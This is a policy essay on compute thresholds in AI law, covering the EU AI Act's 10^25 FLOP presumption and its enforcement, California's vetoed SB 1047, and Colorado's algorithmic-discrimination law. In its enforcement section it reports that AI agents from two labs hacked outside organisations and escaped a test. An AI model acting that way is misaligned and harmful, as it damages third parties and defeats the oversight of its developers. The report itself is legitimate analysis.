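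The European Parliament took its position in June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. Its text proposed duties for developers of any "foundation model", a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data, document the model and register it. If the model generated text or images, they would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used to train it. The Parliament set no size threshold, so a start-up with a small model would have had much the same duties as OpenAI.

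In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The negotiators compromised in December on light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable, and chose training compute to separate the two groups. This choice also suited governments that wanted to protect European start-ups, since no European company was then known to have trained a model above the compute threshold.

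### The 10^25 presumption

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act uses training compute as a proxy and presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It can contest the presumption in the same notification by arguing that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has the burden of proof, and the heavier duties apply if the Commission rejects its argument.

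The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market once 10,000 registered businesses in the Union can use it. The Commission can therefore consider how widely people use a model, but not what they use it for.

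All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exceptions for open-source models. Above the compute threshold, a provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Crossing the threshold triggers tests rather than a ban, and what the provider must then fix depends largely on the results. This is close to the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend.

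### Counting the compute

In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on which computation counts towards the total. Developers have to include pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the computation they use to generate artificial training text, unless that text is publicly available. They can estimate the total from the model's design or from the hardware, but the estimate must be accurate to within about 30 per cent.

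Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate from its design is

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

For the hardware estimate, Meta reported 30.84 million hours of work on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a rated speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. The chips ran at roughly 40 per cent of that speed, which gives

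30.84 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results differ by 16 per cent, and both are around four times the threshold. Meta would have crossed it about a quarter of the way through pretraining. Meta chose the model's size and the amount of text beforehand, so it could have done the first calculation before training began. Under the guidelines, developers should do this and notify the Commission at that point. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is below the threshold, so the systemic-risk rules don't apply to it unless the Commission designates it.

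Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is nearly 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify Llama without taking on a provider's duties, whereas a model it trained from scratch with the same compute would exceed the threshold. The rule sensibly spares thousands of small firms that adapt models with little compute. It is much less suited to low-compute modifications that make a model more dangerous, such as training it to ignore its safety rules.

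Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised on these questions in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They recommended counting, by default, all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also warned that the link between pretraining compute and capability had weakened, partly because newer models do more of their computation after training, while answering questions. They had to rely on limited data and informal conversations with company staff, and wrote that a year earlier "our recommendations would likely have been different".

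### How many models a fixed line catches

When the negotiators agreed on the threshold, the Commission expected it to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that the largest training run of 2023, for Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded the threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, with a median forecast of 165.

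Their method starts with the total supply of compute and works down to individual models:

1. The compute available for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with three times as much weight on the lower one.
2. Developers use 40 per cent of it to train models they release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.
3. The largest model of each year takes between 5 and 50 per cent of that training compute.
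4. The rest follows the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most compute went to models near the top. A computer draws models of each size at random until it has used up the compute for that size.

The pattern in the last step explains why the count accelerates. In the past, the group of models ten times as large has received about ten times as much compute in total. Each model in that group also uses ten times as much, so every tenfold range of size contains about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. A simplified calculation can assume 15 new models a year in every tenfold range, and a largest run that grows fourfold a year from 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure they use for GPT-4o in 2024. The number of new models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold each year is then 15 × log₁₀(largest run / 10^25).

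| Year | Largest run, in FLOP | New models above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 18 |
| 2026 | 6.1 × 10^26 | 27 |
| 2027 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 36 |
| 2028 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 45 |

These add up to 135, which is inside Kumar and Manning's range but below their median. The simplified version starts too low, since about 30 models had already passed the threshold by April 2025. It still shows that a fixed threshold covers more new models every year even if the number near the frontier stays the same.

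Epoch AI's projections, mainly for models above 10^26 FLOP, are based on investment. They estimate the largest training run from the cost of the largest computing cluster, the computation a dollar buys and the length of the run, then assume that the sizes of smaller runs follow the historical pattern. The central scenario has a $200 billion cluster and 235 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The projection falls to 61 models if investment stalls at $30 billion, and rises to 528 if it reaches about $1 trillion. Growth at a constant percentage rate from the 30 models projected for the start of 2027 to 235 three years later would give nearly 120 at the end of 2028. This is higher than Kumar and Manning's median of 81 for that date but within their range of 45 to 148, so the two methods roughly agree.

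Both forecasts come from the same database of notable models and share its gaps, such as the smaller models that Epoch AI does not track. Neither is a forecast of the Commission's workload, because some of the models will never reach the European market and it is unclear whether image and video generators count as general-purpose. Epoch AI also counts a model and its fine-tuned versions as one, so its figures omit modified models that might have a new provider.

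Erben and colleagues thought a compute threshold worked best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. More models than that already exceeded the European threshold when their study appeared. To keep the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run, the Commission would have to raise it about fourfold a year if compute grew at the assumed rate. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and must do so when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object, which either can extend to six, about as long as the 180 days that American exporters once had to wait for a higher computer limit.

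Whether the compute threshold should rise depends on its purpose, and the Act's definitions support arguments on both sides. The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best current models, so a model that only matches GPT-4 no longer has them, even if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP. This is a reason to raise the threshold. But systemic risk includes harm to public health and security, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon in 2023 is not safer because stronger models now exist. Together with algorithmic progress, this is a reason to keep the threshold where it is, or even lower it. The Joint Research Centre study makes the related point that science alone cannot determine which models a threshold should capture.

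### What the omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a package to simplify the Union's digital laws. The European Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

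| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on sexual images of real people without consent and on child sexual abuse material | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, enforced a year later | Unchanged |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
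| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components of products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the preamble, the delay occurred because technical standards were not ready and governments had not set up their supervisory authorities in time. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. A hiring tool that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale indefinitely without complying, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, must comply by August 2027.

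Lawmakers also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's directly applicable rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift truck whose automatic emergency brake fails to recognise a person stepping out in front of it. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They fear that further narrowing the definition of a safety component could put such brakes outside the high-risk category. The omnibus has already clarified that software used solely for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component. The forklift's brake should still qualify, because the definition includes components whose failure would endanger people.

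Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite complaint, that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the omnibus merely delayed the requirements, with changes that were "more cosmetic than real". Both criticisms are partly right. The amendment left most of the requirements for Annex III uses intact, so companies will face much the same burden later, and until then people applying for jobs or loans go without the protection.

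### Enforcement since August 2026

The omnibus did not change the 10^25 threshold or the duties it triggers. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

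The office prefers to start with technical dialogues with developers, which the European Commission calls "a first tool of choice". The Commission reports that most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice on how to meet their duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Refusing is lawful, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. On 24 August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their heavier duties.

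A harder case followed in October, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Union was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear, the article said, whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers dispute how far the law reaches, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). Each side can cite the Act, which excludes research and testing before a model is on the market but does not extend this exclusion to tests in real-world conditions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was still questioning both companies in late November.

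The dispute is about timing, which a compute threshold was supposed to make easy. If only the notification duty applies before the model goes on sale, regulators get an early warning, but the Act provides little protection during the months of testing between notification and sale. Lawmakers could correct this without changing the 10^25 figure.

The AI Office also has limited staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, that would be less than one person for each model above the threshold. The shortage is less severe than this ratio suggests, because many of those models will be old or come from the same few companies, but it still gives the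 Commission a practical reason to raise the threshold. As of early December 2026, the Commission has left the threshold at 10^25 and does not appear to have designated any model below it.

### Why the compute rules came first

The duties based on compute took effect 20 months after negotiators agreed on them. The first binding duties for the uses in Annex III will take effect more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. But the Act's bans also depend on use, and the original eight took effect on schedule in February 2025, so these timelines don't show that inputs make better triggers than uses.

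The duties explain more of the difference. A ban on social scoring needs no technical standard, but the maker of a hiring tool has to show that the tool's data are good enough and its results accurate enough. Engineers have to agree on what that means for hiring, credit and border control. The Act also relies on authorities in 27 countries to supervise most of these systems. General-purpose models have one main supervisor and far fewer providers, and the duties are broad enough for a code of practice to fill in the details. If lawmakers had required detailed standards for every model above 10^25 FLOP, those rules might be late too.

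The compute rules cannot replace the list of uses, but the list does not have to depend on what a provider intends. The new ban on sexual images covers systems made to produce them, as well as any system that lacks adequate safeguards and for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A company that sells a general image generator therefore cannot avoid the ban by saying it intended other uses, a defense OpenAI could have used for GPT-3 under the 2021 proposal.

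Lawmakers wrote this ban after "nudification" apps had spread. It required a new law because the Commission can add high-risk uses to Annex III by delegated act, but cannot ban uses this way. The omnibus took eight months from proposal to publication, which is quick for European legislation but a long time for someone whose picture is already circulating.

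## California's vetoed bill SB 1047: regulate the model or its use?

The European Union put both a compute threshold and a list of uses into one law, but California's debate in 2024 was closer to a choice between them. The legislature passed SB 1047, a bill whose duties depended on how much compute a developer used to train a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it took no account of how people would use the model.

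### Where the number came from

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, contained the first compute threshold any government put into force. Companies had to notify the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. For models trained on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations, as the AI company Cohere explains in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

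The lower threshold was a sensible response to the worry that a small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen, but it did not work well. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM already exceeded the threshold sixfold, apparently without being any more dangerous than earlier models. The threshold was also easy to avoid, because the order treated a model as biological only if most of its training data was biological. A developer could keep the biological share below half and face only the higher general threshold.

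Hooker also complains that no government had justified its compute threshold. No model in use in July 2024 had been trained with 10^26 operations, so the order's threshold was aimed at models that did not exist yet. The order (Federal Register, 2023) also required agencies that fund life-science research to make researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. This screening works whether a customer had help from a large model, a small one or none.

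President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). State Senator Scott Wiener had already used the same figure in SB 1047, along with the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations", but he left out the lower threshold for biology.

### What the bill covered and required

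The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A fine-tuned version would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The cost condition mattered more than it seems to. Heim and Koessler based their estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations on a price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, which they call optimistic. At that price $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the dollar figure would have been the real dividing line. (The two conditions coincide at about $2.57 an hour.) If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the line would also have risen without anyone changing it:

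effective threshold ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 × 2^(years / 2.1)

Ignoring inflation, that gives about 5.3 × 10^26 operations by 2028. The largest training runs have grown much faster than this, so the bill would still have covered more models each year. But it would not have applied to a firm that spent $50 million on a run.

The main duties on developers were these:

- Before training, protect the model from theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol that describes the planned tests.
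- Before release, test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards.
- Afterwards, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state's attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar losses from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it; and other harms of comparable gravity. If a violation caused harm or an imminent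 threat to public safety, the developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a repeat.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute alone should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. SB 1047 largely met this condition, because its ban on release depended on the risk the developer found, not on the model's size. However, the bill did not exempt harmless models, so a developer whose tests found no risk would still have had to pay for an audit every year.

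An earlier version did contain an exemption, but developers had to claim it before training. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Legislators reviewing the bill in June 2024 removed the exemption, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). They could instead have let developers claim it after testing, which would have answered the Chamber's objection and kept compute as a first filter.

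### How the figures could change

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If the agency missed the deadline, the old thresholds would have stayed in force. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave reasons for either lowering or raising the threshold. Better training data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Or models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and testing them would be a waste of time once models a thousand times larger existed.

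The agency could have raised the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could change that figure, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the bill still would not have applied to a run of that size, which cost $7 million on Heim and Koessler's estimate. The committee knew this and accepted that a new law might be necessary if cheap models became dangerous. The arrangement protected start-ups from an overzealous agency, but it also kept the agency from responding to algorithmic progress, which is the main reason to lower a compute threshold.

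### The case for starting with compute

Compute is a crude proxy, but developers can calculate it before training, and Heim and Koessler give further reasons to use it as a first filter. Outsiders can check it, because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. It is also hard to game, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer might be able to lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less capable.

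SB 1047 made use of the outside check. Anyone who ran a computing cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second had to identify customers who used enough compute to train a covered model, and assess whether they meant to. At full speed the smallest such cluster would need

10^26 / 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

for a run at the threshold, or about a month at a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed. A cloud company would notice a customer who rented the whole cluster for a month.

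Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. The newsletter Transformer emphasized this after the veto, in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*. If regulators ignore size and look only at what models can do, somebody has to run expensive tests on every new model, and only the largest companies can easily afford that. This is a strong argument about tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make nerve gas, but it doesn't apply to a rule against biased hiring software, which a small firm can follow without running those tests.

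The Institute for Law and AI, a research group, argues in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* that a threshold can bring a model under scrutiny before anyone knows what it can do. This is useful because larger models sometimes gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Transformer calls the risks "anticipated", meaning they come from abilities that models do not have yet but may soon have. It suggests testing each new generation of the largest models and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous.

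SB 1047 did not list products or settings, but it did list harms, because a tester has to know what to test for. A laboratory can check whether a model gives useful advice about growing a pathogen, but it cannot check for "unforeseen misuse". Supporters sometimes present regulating the model as an approach that needs no list of uses, which is only partly true of this bill.

### The case against compute as a measure

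Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, which competes with much larger companies and makes some of the small models that she praises. But anyone can check her evidence. On a widely used leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters.

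Part of this evidence concerns parameters, when the relevant quantity is compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, training took about 7 × 10^23 operations for the smaller model and about 3.8 × 10^24 for the larger one, roughly five times as many. This is still a clear case of a model doing better with less compute. But both models were far below 10^26 operations, and Transformer could fairly reply in 2024 that the most capable models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Developers' disclosures in 2026 have since weakened that reply.

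Hooker's other examples are harder to answer. Techniques that developers apply after main training, such as letting a model use tools or work through a problem in steps, can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a 20-fold gain, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like an unimproved one trained with 2 × 10^26. A compute threshold also treats two models alike if their developers use equal compute but only one developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests.

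Heim and Koessler say that Hooker's paper "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They are right about the two equal models, since the tests that follow a first filter would show the difference, but not about models below the threshold. Testing can clear a harmless model above the threshold, but no one is obliged to test a dangerous one below it.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a user can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, so a model below the threshold might come to match one above it. This has limits, since a model like GPT-4 might have no good way to use 100,000 times the normal computation. But if a regulator wanted to count the extra compute, the total would depend on how each customer runs the model, so the rule would apply partly to the model's use and not only to what goes into it.

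Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds will also become less effective because they give developers another reason to find methods that need less compute. They do add that incentive, but it is probably small, because a developer that halves the compute for a $200 million run saves $100 million whether or not it also escapes an audit.

Hooker proposes examining the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on several measures, one of which would be compute. Regulators would know roughly how many models to expect, and nobody would have to keep choosing a new threshold. But because a ranking is relative, it would pick out some models even in a year when all were harmless, and would drop a dangerous model once enough higher-ranked ones appeared.

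She is right that nobody can justify 10^26 over some nearby figure, but the same is true of most numbers in law, including speed limits. The figure is easiest to defend on the grounds that, in 2024, nobody had yet seen what a model of that size could do. If that is the reason for the threshold, regulators should raise it once they have tested such models and found them safe. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), researchers still disagreed in 2025 about whether to use compute thresholds, use them only alongside other measures, or avoid them. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which favours governing AI through compute, lists small specialised models and better algorithms among the limits of the approach.

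### The case for regulating applications

Other opponents thought the bill regulated the wrong thing, however well it measured compute. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, compared AI models to electric motors. A motor can run a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he argued that it makes more sense to regulate the bomb than the motor. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, also wanted lawmakers to regulate misuse rather than model development. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every use.

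Several of the companies that the bill would have covered agreed. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The broadcaster KQED reports that start-ups and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Few of the start-ups could have spent $100 million on one training run, but many built products on other companies' models and feared that Meta would stop publishing models for anyone to download.

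Ng's comparison works well for most of the harm that AI does now. The same language model can sort job applications or write birthday cards, and only the first use needs a check for racial bias. Heim and Koessler accept this and think most AI rules should not depend on compute.

The comparison with a motor works badly when the dangerous use needs no separate application. Turning a motor into a bomb requires explosives, a casing and a guidance system, which the law can control. But someone who wants advice on growing a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot at home. The only parties involved are the user, who is already a criminal, and the company that runs the model. To act beforehand, a regulator can deal with the company or with suppliers of materials, as Biden's order did for DNA.

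### Newsom's two objections

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His letter to the state senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), makes two main criticisms. The first is that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. (The Lawrence Livermore laboratory used the same words about computer export limits that ignored clusters.) The second is that the bill did not consider whether people would use a model in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, but applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

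Newsom's point about small models is a good argument for adding to the bill, perhaps with a working version of the federal threshold for biology models, but a poor one for vetoing it, since the veto left models of every size free of the proposed duties. The point also conflicts with his concern for innovation, because a law covering every potentially dangerous model regardless of size would have reached many more companies.

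The point about basic functions is weaker than it sounds, because SB 1047 put its duties on the developer, mostly once for each model, and not on every business that used one. A dentist who booked appointments with a covered model would have had no duties under the bill. Considering the setting would not have helped with the harms in the bill either, because someone could ask a model about viruses from a bedroom, which is not a high-risk environment, without involving any sensitive data. The objection is much stronger as a criticism of the state's priorities, since SB 1047 would have done nothing for someone who lost a job because of faulty software. Newsom noted that more than a dozen other bills on specific AI risks had become law in the previous 30 days.

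Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that a California-only law might well be justified. But the governor wanted a rule based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

### Can developers answer for uses they cannot foresee?

The Chamber of Commerce was right that no developer can predict every use, but the bill required only reasonable care, and only against critical harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm from other software to which the model had not materially contributed. A developer can test whether its model gives useful answers about nerve agents without knowing who will ask or why.

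The difficulty is greater when a developer publishes a model's parameters, because anyone can then retrain it. The Assembly committee compared a leaked description, which suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's guidance, which implied that a customer could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification up to the bill's fine-tuning threshold.

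The final text required developers to test for risks from such modifications before release, though it did not ask for a guarantee. Developers can do this by trying to remove the safeguards themselves and seeing what the model will then do. If the result is dangerous, a company that keeps the model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but one that has published the parameters cannot take them back. The bill's shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the company's control. SB 1047 would therefore have been hardest on open models. Supporters could defend this by pointing out that publication is irreversible, but it would have hurt the researchers and small firms that depend on such models.

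### Do existing laws already cover the harm?

Fraud, hacking and murder are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses, and SB 1047 would have left the laws against them in place. Those laws may be enough for common harms of limited size. Police and courts see many phishing cases, for example, and can learn from them.

Lawsuits and criminal penalties are much less useful against a rare catastrophe. A hacker who owns $100,000 and causes $500 million of damage can pay for only 0.02 per cent of it. Prosecutors may never find the culprit, and prison will not deter a person who is willing to die in an attack.

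Opponents can point more persuasively to negligence law than to criminal law, because developers already owe other people reasonable care. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* even suggests that courts could treat very large training compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. If so, the bill might have added little except paperwork. But a negligence case normally begins after someone is hurt, and the victim has to prove that the developer was careless and that this contributed to someone else's crime. SB 1047 would have created the test records needed for such a case and let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. These would have been substantial additions to existing law for mass-casualty weapons, but not for most everyday misuse.

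### Early rules or waiting?

Both sides argued from uncertainty about future models. Wiener's supporters said the state should require tests now because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. Hooker argued that the state has no sound basis for choosing a threshold, since nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. An early rule is worth its cost if

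chance of a catastrophe per year × share of catastrophes prevented × damage > yearly cost of the rule.

Suppose the rule costs $100 million a year and prevents one catastrophe in ten (both figures are invented). If each catastrophe does $500 million of damage, the smallest cyberattack loss on the bill's list, the rule saves only $50 million a year even if one is otherwise certain to happen every year, so it is not worth the cost. If each does $100 billion of damage, the rule pays for itself when the yearly chance is above 1 per cent. When the risk is uncertain, this favours regulating early against the very worst harms and waiting on the rest. The bill's $500 million threshold was low, given that its supporters mostly talked about pandemics and human extinction.

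By Collingridge's reasoning, it also matters which mistake is easier to undo. Hooker warns that policies are hard to change once a government has introduced them, and the one-tonne threshold in European chemicals law has lasted for 20 years. But Trump ended Biden's reporting rule by signing an order, while nobody can take back a published model. That favours early duties to test and report, which are easy to withdraw, over early bans.

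People had already named all the harms in SB 1047, so they were not really unforeseeable. The bill's most helpful provision for uses that nobody has imagined was probably the 72-hour incident report, which covered cases where a model acted without a user's request.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill, for advice. The resulting report, by Bommasani and colleagues, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing a threshold. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold but attached lighter duties to it.

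## Two use-based state laws: Colorado on automated decisions, California on companion chatbots

Colorado had already passed an AI law based on use when Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored how people would use a model. Colorado's law applied to software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Legislators named these uses in advance, but the original law never took effect. In 2025, California passed a law, also based on use, covering companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. It was a response to the suicides of several users, and it has been in force since January 2026.

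### Colorado's list of decisions

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to any "high-risk" AI system, regardless of the model's size. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to, or the price of, something in one of eight areas: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped someone make the decision and could change the result.

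The Act targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an AI system treats or affects people of different ages, races, sexes and so on. Because these differences were already unlawful, the Act mainly added a duty to look for them.

Legislators did not need to predict these uses. American civil-rights law had already covered hiring, lending and housing for decades. In October 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

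The Act divided its duties between developers, who make a system, and deployers, who use it. Suppose a finance company with 200 employees buys a scoring model and uses it to decide on car loans. (A bank could have been exempt if its own regulator had equivalent rules.) The Act would have worked like this:

1. The developer tells the lender what kinds of data it used to train the model, how it tested for discrimination and how the lender should not use the model.
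2. The lender sets up a risk-management programme and writes an impact assessment, which it repeats every year and after any substantial change to the model.
3. Before deciding, the lender tells the applicant that it is using the system.
4. If it refuses the loan, the lender gives its main reasons, how far the score contributed, and the type and source of the data. The applicant can correct wrong data and appeal, to a human being if that is technically feasible.
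5. If the lender discovers that the model has discriminated, it tells the state's attorney general within 90 days.

Suppose also that the model marks down people who recently moved house, although moving doesn't predict whether they will repay, and that this excludes many more applicants from one ethnic group. A rejected applicant sees only their own file and could hardly notice the pattern. The lender could find it by comparing thousands of decisions, so the second step mattered most. A lender with fewer than 50 employees could skip that step if it used the model as intended, did not train it on its own data, and passed on any assessment the developer had written.

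### Two and a half years of postponement

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on 17 May 2024 but asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In a special session that August, they delayed its start to June 2026. Technology companies had complained about the cost and the likely effect on innovation, StateScoop reports, and a working group set up by Polis delivered a replacement framework in March 2026.

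On 9 April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act. It made six constitutional claims and alleged that the Act would force developers to promote the state's views on topics such as racial justice (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*). The Justice Department asked to join the suit, arguing that the Act violated equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in impact while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. On 27 April, without deciding whether the Act was constitutional, a magistrate judge granted both sides' request to suspend enforcement until the court ruled on the injunction xAI planned to seek (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)).

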